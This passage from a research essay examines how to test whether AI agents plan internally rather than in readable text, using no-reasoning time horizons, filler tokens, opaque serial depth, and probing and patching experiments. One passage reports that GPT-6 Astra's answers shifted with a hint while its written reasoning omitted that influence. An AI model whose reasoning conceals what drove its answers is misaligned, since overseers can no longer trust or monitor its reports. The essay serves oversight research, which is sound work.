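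The study measured difficulty on two scales. One was the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The other was the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a successful attempt, out of eight attempts per question. The researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

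They then fitted the same kind of logistic curve as METR. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon without reasoning was about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The horizon in human time had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691), and the horizon in tokens every 437 days (341 to 571).

METR's original estimate for software tasks with reasoning was a doubling every 182 days, about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4. They attribute most of the later progress to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single pass. This is plausible because developers began training models to reason at length during that period, but the two trends were also measured on different tasks.

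The three-minute figure has a 95% interval from less than one minute to about an hour. Some questions test factual recall, so a better score can reflect more knowledge. But answering immediately may be unfamiliar to models trained to reason first, which would make the measured horizon too low. Ward and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on what models can work out without writing. They don't claim that models hide reasoning.

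GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better than the trend predicted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured its horizon on competition maths without reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the trend's rate of one doubling every 373 days, that increase would have taken more than three years. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

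The benchmark suite in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* was too easy to measure Astra well. Astra got at least 98% of the questions right on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no upper limit to the interval. Ward and colleagues then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes (8 minutes to 1 hour). Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. They had previously predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

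A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every two-hour task, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The objection seems right, because the upper limit depends almost entirely on the imaginary tasks. The 80% horizon is less sensitive to them, at about 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them.

The results for individual benchmarks are more useful for judging planning. These are four of them, all without written reasoning:

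| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 correct | GPT-6 Astra correct | Astra's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes (17 to 41) |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes (0.8 to 2.1) |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds (14 to 23) |

The Tower of London is a puzzle psychologists use to test planning. Astra's horizon on it is more than 80 times shorter than on competition maths, so an overall horizon of 20 or 30 minutes doesn't mean Astra can silently plan for that long. Chess is also an imperfect test of planning, because a model can recognize a familiar pattern of pieces without working through the moves.

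Astra seems able to follow longer chains than earlier models. It answered every question correctly on a task with up to ten successive lookups, where GPT-5.5 got 63% right. Solving a star graph backwards takes a similar series of lookups, so GPT-5.4's seven-step limit is probably out of date. Testing Astra on the star graphs would settle this.

### Filler tokens

Removing written reasoning also removes computation, since the model makes fewer forward passes before it answers. Filler between the problem and the answer restores some of that computation without the written reasoning. It can be any text with no useful content, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. As a comment on Redwood Research's blog explains, the model can work on the problem at each filler token and use the results at the answer token. Filler before the problem wouldn't help, because the computation at each token can't use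 anything that comes after it.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports negative results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, but Greenblatt found in 2025 that newer models do benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when it first read the numbers from 1 to 300. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin and repetitions of the problem worked about as well. When the prompt said filler would follow but included none, the score was 45.8%, so the improvement came from the extra tokens themselves.

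The effect on Astra was larger. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, 500 filler tokens raised its score on competition maths by 12.4 points, from a baseline of 77.1%, but only ten filler tokens lowered its score on numerical questions about scheming by 14.2 points. Filler can evidently hurt a model's performance as well as improve it, so an evaluator should try several lengths.

Filler can't fully replace the computation that written reasoning provides. It adds positions where the model can work in parallel, but in a standard model it doesn't increase the number of steps that can run in sequence. A line the model writes, such as "green powder", can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, but filler can't because the evaluator chooses it in advance. If an agent does much better with normal reasoning than with filler, the content of the text probably matters, either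 as memory or because it allows more steps in sequence.

Parallel work can still help with lookahead. To trace eight machines, a model could work out the combined effect of each consecutive pair at the same time, then combine the four results into two and the two into one. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps. An agent that solves an eight-machine task in one pass has therefore looked eight machines ahead, but it may have taken fewer than eight steps in sequence.

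### Opaque serial depth

Experiments show what a model managed to do without writing, but they can't rule out that it could do more with better prompting. A limit based on the model's architecture would be stronger evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed one called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation the model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as a written token.

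They measure length as circuit depth, the fewest elementary operations in sequence that a circuit of reasonable size needs to compute the same function. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. For example, adding 1,024 numbers has depth 10, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Finding this minimum is usually infeasible, so the researchers calculate an upper bound from the model's actual design. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest.

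Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the definition more precise by specifying what counts as an interpretable step. Roughly, the step must output text, using tokens whose meanings came from the model's initial training. The online version of their work, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, activations of *d* numbers and a context of *T* tokens:

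depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *T* + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

A model with 60 layers, *d* = 8,192 and *T* = 131,072 has an opaque serial depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the context adds only 60. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its longest computation can grow to about 5 million operations, but its opaque serial depth stays at 5,160 because the count restarts at each written token. If it instead ran through its layers four times before writing each token, its opaque serial depth would rise to about 20,600.

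The bound limits how much serial work can happen between one written token and the next, so an agent that writes a ten-token command can do up to that much work ten times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently. But this result is about how the required depth grows with problem size, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular model can trace eight machines in one pass.

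In practice, the bounds are far too loose to answer that question. They allow thousands of operations, while GPT-5.4 managed at most seven steps in a star graph. Bounds this high can't show that a search took place, though a low bound could rule out a very long silent one.

Astra also shows that depth can be a poor predictor of ability. It has a recurrent design, so it can pass internal results back through its layers without writing them down. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet its maths horizon without reasoning was more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research considers greater depth a possible cause of the change in Astra's reasoning but says the cause is unclear. Training or more efficient use of the same depth could also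 explain it.

### Planning in text and search in the weights

Suppose a model plans well when it can write out its reasoning but not at all when it can't. People have long disagreed about what this shows. Some say the model can plan, because its trained weights produced every word of the reasoning. Others say this isn't evidence of search inside the weights, because each forward pass may have done only one simple lookup.

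Both sides are right, but they answer different questions. The first side's question is whether the model plans when it can write out its reasoning. Someone who multiplies two seven-digit numbers on paper can multiply, even if they can't do it in their head. Unlike in FLARE, where the scaffold did the searching, the model itself selects which option to consider and controls how far to follow it and when to stop.

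The second side tests whether the model can look ahead without writing out its reasoning. A model can learn to search in writing without being able to run the whole search in one pass. The star graphs are good evidence of this, because models could learn to search only five steps deep without writing, but at least twenty with it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also reports that models' activations generally contain limited information about the later steps of their reasoning.

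The key task can give different answers to the two questions:

| Gets both twins right | Does the model plan when it may write? | Do the weights look ahead unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| With normal reasoning only | Yes, if changing the reasoning changes the choice | No evidence at this depth |
| With normal reasoning and with filler, but not when answering immediately | Yes, though it may not need the content of the text | Probably, if it has extra tokens to work with |
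| In all three conditions | Yes, though it may not need the text | Probably, if the rules are new and surface cues don't give the answer away |
| In none of them | No evidence at this depth | No evidence at this depth |

Whether an agent plans in text or internally matters for oversight, because an overseer can read only the planning done in text. If the question is only whether the agent will cope with an unfamiliar project, planning in text is just as good as planning internally. Evaluators should therefore say whether their test is meant to show where an agent plans or whether it will cope with unfamiliar projects.

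### When the model fails without reasoning

A model that has learned to reason before every answer may do badly without reasoning because the format is unfamiliar. The simplest check is to have the model also answer the questions about single machines without reasoning. If it gets these wrong, its failure on the deeper tasks is weak evidence about its planning.

The evaluator can also make the format more familiar by putting several examples of immediate answers in the prompt, or by briefly training the model to answer this way. Xu and colleagues found that examples and fine-tuning gave similar limits on star graphs, and that fine-tuning did at least as well for every model on which they could try both. It is safer to train on easy questions in the same format than on the key task, because training on the key task might teach the model a shortcut.

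A length cap is less disruptive than a ban. If an agent needs writing to trace the chain, it should need more text for each extra machine. It might handle two machines with 50 tokens but need 200 for eight. If 50 tokens are enough at every depth, the agent may be tracing much of the chain in its activations, or it may have found a cue that makes tracing unnecessary.

### Whether the text drives the choice

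Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can look like excellent planning. For example, an agent might choose the far cupboard from habit and then justify the choice with a correct account of the mill and the kiln.

OpenAI tested Astra's reasoning by making a controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and checking whether it affected the answers. A second model judged from the reasoning whether the change had played a part. On health questions involving a patient's opinion and in a test about destructive actions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the change. Astra also wrote shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often wrote almost none.

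This is good evidence that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. The reasoning may still have affected the answer, since an answer can depend on both the hint and the written argument. OpenAI also found that Astra's final answers to the health questions mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so an evaluator should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

The evaluator can easily add the same test to the key task by including, in half of the runs, a note saying that the last visitor liked the far cupboard. If the note makes the agent choose the far cupboard more often but the agent's reasoning never mentions the note, the written account of the machines is incomplete. Editing the line about the kiln then shows whether that account still affects the choice.

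If an agent still gets both twins right after the evaluator deletes all the reasoning, it didn't need the text, however sensible the text looked. If the rules are also new and there are no surface cues, the agent most likely looked ahead in its activations.

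## Looking for plans in the model's internal activity

Suppose an agent in a minimal scaffold gets both twins of the key task right with a one-word answer and no written reasoning. Its activations may have tracked the stone through the machines, or it may have a cached policy that responds to some pattern in the rules without representing what happens to the stone. New rules and varied wording make a cached policy less likely, but an evaluator can only remove the cues they have thought of. On familiar work such as bug fixing, the two explanations often predict the same actions. An evaluator has to examine the model's internal activity to tell them apart.

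### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. In the key task, a probe could use the activations just before the answer to predict whether the red stone will end up as a white or a black disc. If its predictions are accurate on new tasks, the activations contain information about a future state.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but there is nothing to plan. The probe may also be working out the colour of the disc itself, since the rules in the prompt determine it. Researchers therefore use simple probes and compare them with baselines, such as a probe on an untrained network or a predictor that sees only the text.

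Comparing probes with a text baseline can change the conclusion. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and trained probes to predict what type of event would come next, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat the base rate at least four events ahead, but beat predictors trained on the text so far only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore have come from the text already written.

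Patching and steering test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Patching copies activations from one run into another, at a chosen layer and token. Steering adds a direction to the activations, such as the one a probe associates with "white disc". If the output then changes as predicted, the altered activations influence it.

Researchers can sometimes read information from a model's activations without being able to change its behaviour by steering them. With strong steering, Jung and colleagues could raise or lower the share of social events in OLMo's stories but not in Gemma's, although their probes worked about as well on both models. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could read from the activations how decisively an agent favoured an action. Steering towards a particular action produced it in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as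 steering in a random direction. Replacing the activations at up to 12 reasoning tokens redirected the agent in 20.8% of cases. The paper acknowledges that a failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the model may also store it elsewhere.

### Planning for a word

The best evidence of internal planning in language models concerns single words. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The smaller models could often work out the later word but still got the word before it wrong. In a similar task, they correctly gave "1" as the number of dogs left, but wrote "are" before it.

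Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks called transcoders to split the activations into features that ideally each respond to one concept. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the models less likely to write "an". Where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features seem to work partly through intermediate features that promote the right article. This is convincing evidence of planning, but only about one word ahead.

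The evidence from rhyming couplets is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the models didn't adapt the earlier words in the line to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word of each line and steered again, the models produced the new rhyme just as often after the original line as after the steered one.

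A model may not need to plan a rhyme at all. If the first line ends in "fright", the model can look back at that word when it reaches the end of the second line. *Where's the Plan?* tested whether models do this or store the rhyme at the line break, before the second line begins. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. The researchers then ran the same prompts with a different last word, such as "fear", and copied activations from those runs into the original ones. These are the rates at which the second line switched to the new rhyme, with all layers patched at once:

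| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All three models' activations contained the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma used it there. Patching a single layer in Gemma redirected 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). Attention heads move information between tokens, and five of them reproduced about 90% of this effect. Random sets of heads reproduced none of it.

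Even Gemma may not have chosen a word in advance. The five heads carry information from the last word to the line break, and that information may be only the sound to match. The experiment also didn't test whether the rest of the line changed to suit the new rhyme, and it used only five pairs of prompts.

The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen. Hanna and Ameisen report "forward planning" in its larger versions when they write couplets, while *Where's the Plan?* finds no active planning site there. But both studies changed the rhyme by altering activations at the end of the first line, and a model that only looks back at that line when it reaches the rhyme would respond the same way, so the couplets are weak evidence that Qwen plans its rhymes.

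### How far ahead the information reaches

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* applied a set of probes called Tele-Lens to two models as they reasoned in writing through 12 tasks. The models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In the 7-billion model, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was 51%, about chance, when one digit was left to count, and 97% after the last digit. The probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for tokens further ahead.

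On common-sense questions, the probes could partly predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately, so they probably reflect an initial guess rather than a finished plan.

The researchers conclude that the models are short-sighted. Their results show that the models don't compute the answer to the counting task in advance, but a model can have a plan without knowing the answer. "Count the digits one by one, then report the result" is a complete plan, and someone following it doesn't know the answer until the end. A better probe for this plan would look for the upcoming operations. The researchers came closest to this when they tried to predict the total length of the reasoning, but the predictions mostly failed. They worked on the counting task, where the length depends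 on the length of the input, which the model can see.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found longer horizons, using small GPT-style models that they trained on either an artificial grammar or finding paths through graphs. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much information the codes from before the output shared with those from later steps. For two codes *A* and *B*, this mutual information is

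*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))], summed over all pairs of values

The mutual information between two codes is zero when knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, but in path-finding it stayed high. On short paths, the early activations shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

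The study also looked for signs that the model considered paths it didn't take. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When a model with standard training gave one correct path, its early activations had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. Having information about an unused path is closer to planning in the strong sense than predicting a single future is, because planning involves alternatives. However, the researchers didn't intervene on the activations, so the unused path may have played no part in the choice. They also say that mutual information doesn't measure planning directly.

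These results conflict most clearly on graph tasks. In one Tele-Lens task, models had to determine whether two nodes were connected, and probes could not predict the answer until the reasoning had traced a complete path or cycle. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' small models, however, had information about later nodes before they wrote any. This is probably because the Tele-Lens models could search in writing, while the small models had to start naming the path immediately. The measures also differ. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report mutual information relative to the highest value in the same task, so a high score doesn't mean that a probe could name the later nodes. A planning horizon measured in one format may not hold in another.

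### Networks that play Sokoban and chess

A negative result is hard to interpret unless the same methods find planning where it exists. Game-playing networks are the best positive controls available. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network that plays Sokoban to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would move when it next entered the square and which direction it would next push a box off the square. These predictions formed routes, which the network extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

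Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and edited the network's plan, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels when the edit changed its own planned path, and in 56% to 81% when the edit changed a box's. Edits of the same size from untrained probes succeeded in 28% to 34% of levels for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's.

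*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the mechanism in a similar network. The paper identifies 59 channels, or layers of the network's internal map of the board, that store future moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some of the learned connections extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. When the researchers changed the channels for box movement, the agent took a different action that they had chosen in 86.3% of cases.

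*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that after researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. A network that was only executing a fixed sequence of moves would not recover in this way.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela. They ran it without the engine's usual search, so it chose each move in a single forward pass. They made small changes to positions that altered Leela's choice but barely affected a weaker network, so that simple heuristics were unlikely to explain the difference. Then they copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's second move would land,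 after the opponent's reply, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares not directly involved in the first move or the change, the largest effect averaged 0.55. A probe could identify the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the results varied greatly between sets of puzzles. It also reported signs that Leela considers several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Their study used puzzles selected because they were difficult and Leela solved them, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

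A model can look ahead and still choose a bad move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles where Leela's middle layers represented the right move but it played a different one. The same patching and probing methods showed that its lookahead still worked on these puzzles. Later layers favoured safer moves, and steering against that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard may likewise have predicted the right outcome before a habit overrode the prediction.

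These networks are much easier to study than a language-model agent. Each was trained on a single game, and each square of the board has a fixed place in the activations, so the researchers knew where to look. A language model has no such fixed place for the disc that a red stone will become. The results show that networks can learn to plan internally and that these methods can detect it, but they don't show that language models do the same.

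### From words to actions

Most language-model studies look for a coming word or answer, while an agent has to choose actions that change its environment. A few studies come closer to the agent case. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) found that models solving blocks-world problems represent their next few moves, with accuracy falling as the number of steps grows. Mehta and Datta studied an agent's activations over a whole task, but they measured its sensitivity to a written plan.

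*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) contains the experiment closest to a test of internal planning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through a grid towards a goal. The researchers patched the model by replacing its activations with those from runs where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time never changed the action in 456 attempts, while patching all layers always did. When both runs called for the same action, patching never changed it in 144 attempts.

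This shows that the action depends on the position of the agent or goal, but a cached policy would also explain that. A rule such as "if the goal is to the right, go right" uses both positions without predicting anything. A test for planning has to change what the model predicts will happen without changing its representation of the current state.

### The missing experiment

The key task allows this. The prediction to change is the colour of the disc that the stone will become. The evaluator needs an open model that gets both twins right without written reasoning. Two machines are a sensible start, since Xu and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B could search five steps deep in a single pass. The evaluator should also vary which disc opens the safe, which gives four versions:

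| The stone becomes | The safe needs | Right choice | Predicted choice after reversing the represented disc colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| White disc | White disc | Far | Near |
| Black disc | Black disc | Far | Near |
| White disc | Black disc | Near | Far |
| Black disc | White disc | Near | Far |

The experiment then has four steps:

1. Train a probe to read the disc's colour from the activations before the answer. Each colour goes equally often with "near" and "far", so the probe can't succeed by reading the decision.
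2. Take a run where both the disc and the safe are white, and copy in only the disc colour from a run where both are black. Both runs choose "far" on their own. If the model uses the predicted disc to decide, the patched run should choose "near", because a black disc doesn't open this safe.
3. Do the same with the two versions where the right choice is "near". The patched run should now choose "far".
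4. Repeat the patches with a disc of the same colour and with a random change of the same size. Neither should alter the choice. After the real patch, also ask what the kiln does to each powder. If that answer changes, the patch has altered the model's reading of the rules and not just its prediction.

In steps 2 and 3, neither original run made the predicted choice, so the patch can't be copying a finished decision. The same edit should also push the model towards "near" with one safe and towards "far" with the other, which rules out a general bias. A cached policy that links patterns in the rules directly to "far" wouldn't be expected to produce these results.

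The evaluator should compare the results of patching with the errors the model makes without it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) patched a language model between 100 pairs of similar game boards. In 10 of those pairs, the model already played the other board's best move before any patching.

A model might also work backwards from the safe, representing the stone it needs and perhaps never the disc it will get. The evaluator should look for a representation of the stone too and patch it in the same way. If neither patch works, the model may still be planning, because the information could be spread across many layers, as it seemed to be in GPT-OSS-20B. To find out whether the procedure can detect planning at all, the evaluator could first run it on a small model trained to solve the key task by a known method.

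To test whether the model also compares alternatives, the evaluator can add a second far cupboard with its own stone. If both stones lead to the right disc and the evaluator reverses the prediction for the one the model prefers, a model that compares alternatives should switch to the other far cupboard, not the near one.

All of this requires access to the model's activations. *Unlocking the Future* notes that outsiders can't inspect closed models such as ChatGPT, so only the developer, or an evaluator the developer gives access to, could run the experiment on most leading agents.

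## Combining the controls in one experiment

Each control described so far rules out one explanation for an agent's success, but applying them one at a time can miss how they affect each other. For instance, an oracle plan might help only on tasks that need lookahead, or only when the agent can't write out its reasoning. A crossed design, which runs every combination of the controls, can detect these interactions.

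### Twelve conditions and five outcomes

The design varies three things:

- the task, which either needs lookahead or doesn't;
- the plan in the prompt, which is an oracle plan, a sham plan or missing altogether;
- visible reasoning, which is on or off.

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions, or cells. In every cell, the agent runs in the same minimal scaffold, with the same tools and limits.

The twins of the key task can serve as the tasks that need lookahead. In the control tasks, the evaluator puts 100 coins in one cupboard and 10 in the other, so the agent can choose correctly by counting coins. The far cupboard should hold the 100 coins in half of these tasks, and extra doors should replace the machines so that both kinds of task take the same number of actions. If an oracle plan helps as much on the control tasks as on the lookahead tasks, it is probably serving as a checklist rather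 than a substitute for lookahead.

The evaluator should record five outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| First choice | Whether the agent uses the key on the right cupboard |
| Step accuracy | The share of later steps that are correct given the state at the time |
| Completion | Whether the agent gets the larger reward available and carries it through the last door |
| Recovery | The share of runs that still finish after a setback planted by the evaluator |
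| Cost | Tokens, time and money, both per run and per completed run |

Every agent should face the same setback, such as a door that closes again after the agent opens it. If the test relied on agents' own mistakes, a careful agent would have few to recover from, and those few might be unusually hard to fix. For this part of the test, a wrong code should reduce the agent's budget instead of ending the run.

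Cost per success can be misleading on its own. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that handwritten plans reduced it from 3.6 cents to 2.8 cents, but only because more runs succeeded. The cost per run stayed at about 1.4 cents.

### Splitting success into planning and execution

If an agent can succeed only by forming a correct plan and then carrying it out, then

completion without a plan = P(correct plan) × P(correct execution, given a correct plan)

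In the oracle-plan condition, the agent already has a correct plan, so its completion rate estimates the last term. Dividing one rate by the other gives

P(correct plan) = completion without a plan / completion with an oracle plan

This doesn't require every step to be equally reliable, as the formula *p*^*n* does, because the oracle-plan condition measures execution over the whole run.

These invented numbers compare an agent with two possible successors:

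| Agent | Completion without a plan | Completion with an oracle plan | Estimated chance of a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Successor A | 54% | 90% | 60% |
| Successor B | 45% | 50% | 90% |

Successor A improves by 24 points and successor B by only 15, but B plans better than A, whose whole gain comes from execution.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between human errors. *Disentangling task-selection failures from task-execution failures in task switching* (Moretti, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who sets out to visit his mother but absent-mindedly walks towards his office. When he reaches her house, he tries to open the door with his office key. His first mistake is pursuing the wrong task, and his second is carrying out the right task wrongly.

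Psychologists use multinomial processing trees to estimate how often each kind of mistake happens. *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models* explains that these models treat a response as the result of hidden processes, each of which succeeds with some probability. For example, someone who fails to recognize a word in a memory test may still guess correctly.

Guessing matters in the key task too, because an agent that picks a cupboard at random is right half the time. If the agent works out the answer with probability *k* and otherwise guesses evenly, it chooses correctly with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A 60% chance of a "correct plan" then means the agent worked out the answer only 20% of the time, and a 90% chance means it did so 80% of the time. Successor B's improvement is therefore much larger than it first appears.

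Moretti and colleagues also describe a more direct way to measure slips, which is to give participants a third response button that is wrong for both tasks. Pressing it is probably a slip. The key task could similarly include a third cupboard that is visibly empty. If the agent opens it in 3% of runs, slips probably also account for about 3 percentage points of its other wrong choices. However, these methods estimate proportions over many trials and can't reliably classify a single mistake.

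In the key task, the evaluator can check the split because the agent's first choice is visible. Suppose the original agent chooses correctly in 60% of runs without a plan. If the split is right, about half of those runs should finish, the same share as with an oracle plan. If 70% of them finish, the oracle plan may be hindering the agent, or the agent may choose correctly mostly on tasks that are easy to finish. Most benchmarks don't allow this check because nobody can observe whether the agent's plan was correct.

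### When the split gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that planning and execution succeed independently. They may not, because some tasks are harder in both respects. In this invented example, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and training improves only execution:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct plan, before and after | 90% | 30% | 60% |
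| Execution before training | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Completion without a plan before training | 81% | 3% | 42% |
| Execution after training | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Completion without a plan after training | 81% | 27% | 54% |

Dividing the averages gives a planning estimate of 84% before training and 60% after. Planning therefore seems to have become much worse, although it hasn't changed. The first estimate is too high because nearly all the successful runs were on easy tasks, where the agent also plans well. To reduce this error, the evaluator can calculate the split separately for each combination of machines and doors.

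The formula also assumes that all correct plans are equally easy to carry out. If the agent's own plan has 10 steps and the oracle plan has 30, the oracle-plan condition will underestimate how well the agent carries out its own plan. One solution is to try several correct plans. Oota and colleagues did something similar with types of plan. They ran each model on every task with each of four types, regardless of which type the model would have chosen. This showed whether a model failed because it chose the wrong type or because it couldn't solve the task with any of them. On every benchmark, the models did worse when they chose the type themselves than when they always used the best single type.

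Trying several plans also gives the agent more chances to succeed by luck. If four plans each succeed half the time at random, at least one of them will succeed on 94% of tasks. The evaluator should therefore repeat each plan before concluding that one suits a task better than another.

Replanning during a run also makes the formula inaccurate, but in a different way. Suppose an agent starts with a correct plan 40% of the time and carries out correct plans half the time, but also recovers from one in six of its wrong plans and completes the task. It completes 20% + 10% = 30% of runs, and the formula again gives a planning estimate of 60%. An agent can often recover from a wrong plan in bug fixing, but it can't recover from a wrong choice of cupboard in the key task, because the key breaks.

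Execution can also affect later planning. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes a system that generates videos of procedures such as cooking fried rice, choosing each action based on the video so far. Replacing its planner with correct actions raised task success by 5.49%. But adding a memory, without changing the planner or the video generator, raised the judged accuracy of its plans by 7.49%. A planner makes better plans when it is given clearer results, so better execution can look like better planning. Scoring the first choice avoids this problem because no execution errors have occurred yet.

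### An oracle plan that does more than replace planning

The last assumption is that an oracle plan replaces the agent's planning and has no other effect. But a plan that mentions where things are may also help the agent keep track of the situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of models playing Sokoban and other grid games, with one model setting subgoals and the other choosing actions. Giving a pair of GPT-5.6 models correct facts about the current state, without advice about what to do, raised their success rate from 47.2% to 84.1%.

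This gain came at least partly from the content of the extra text. In a separate test, a small Qwen model's share of useful first moves rose from 32.2% to 80.9% when it was given correct facts. The share was 29.2% with random facts and 35.8% with true but unimportant ones. Misread images probably explain part of the effect in these games. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed about the state in 41.6% of comparisons when they saw screenshots, but in 2.5% when they read text.

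An oracle plan that contains facts about the current state would make execution look better than it is and planning look worse. To avoid this, the evaluator can write oracle plans that list only actions, or give the same summary of the current state in every condition. Adding a condition with the summary but no plan would show how much the summary helps by itself.

Supplying a plan can also make a task harder. Liu and colleagues found that adding sensible early steps to a coding agent's plan could reduce its success, particularly when they clashed with the model's usual way of working. Suppose an agent forms a correct plan 80% of the time and carries out its own plans 60% of the time, but carries out an unfamiliar oracle plan only 45% of the time. It completes 48% of runs without a supplied plan, so the formula gives an impossible planning estimate of 107%. An estimate clearly above 100%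 shows that an assumption has failed, but a smaller error of the same kind would go unnoticed. Testing several versions of the oracle plan, including one in the agent's usual order, would help reveal such errors.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

An interaction is a difference between differences. For example, reasoning and task type interact if reasoning improves success more on lookahead tasks than on control tasks. This seems to be evidence that reasoning helps with planning, though the result can depend on how the evaluator measures improvement.

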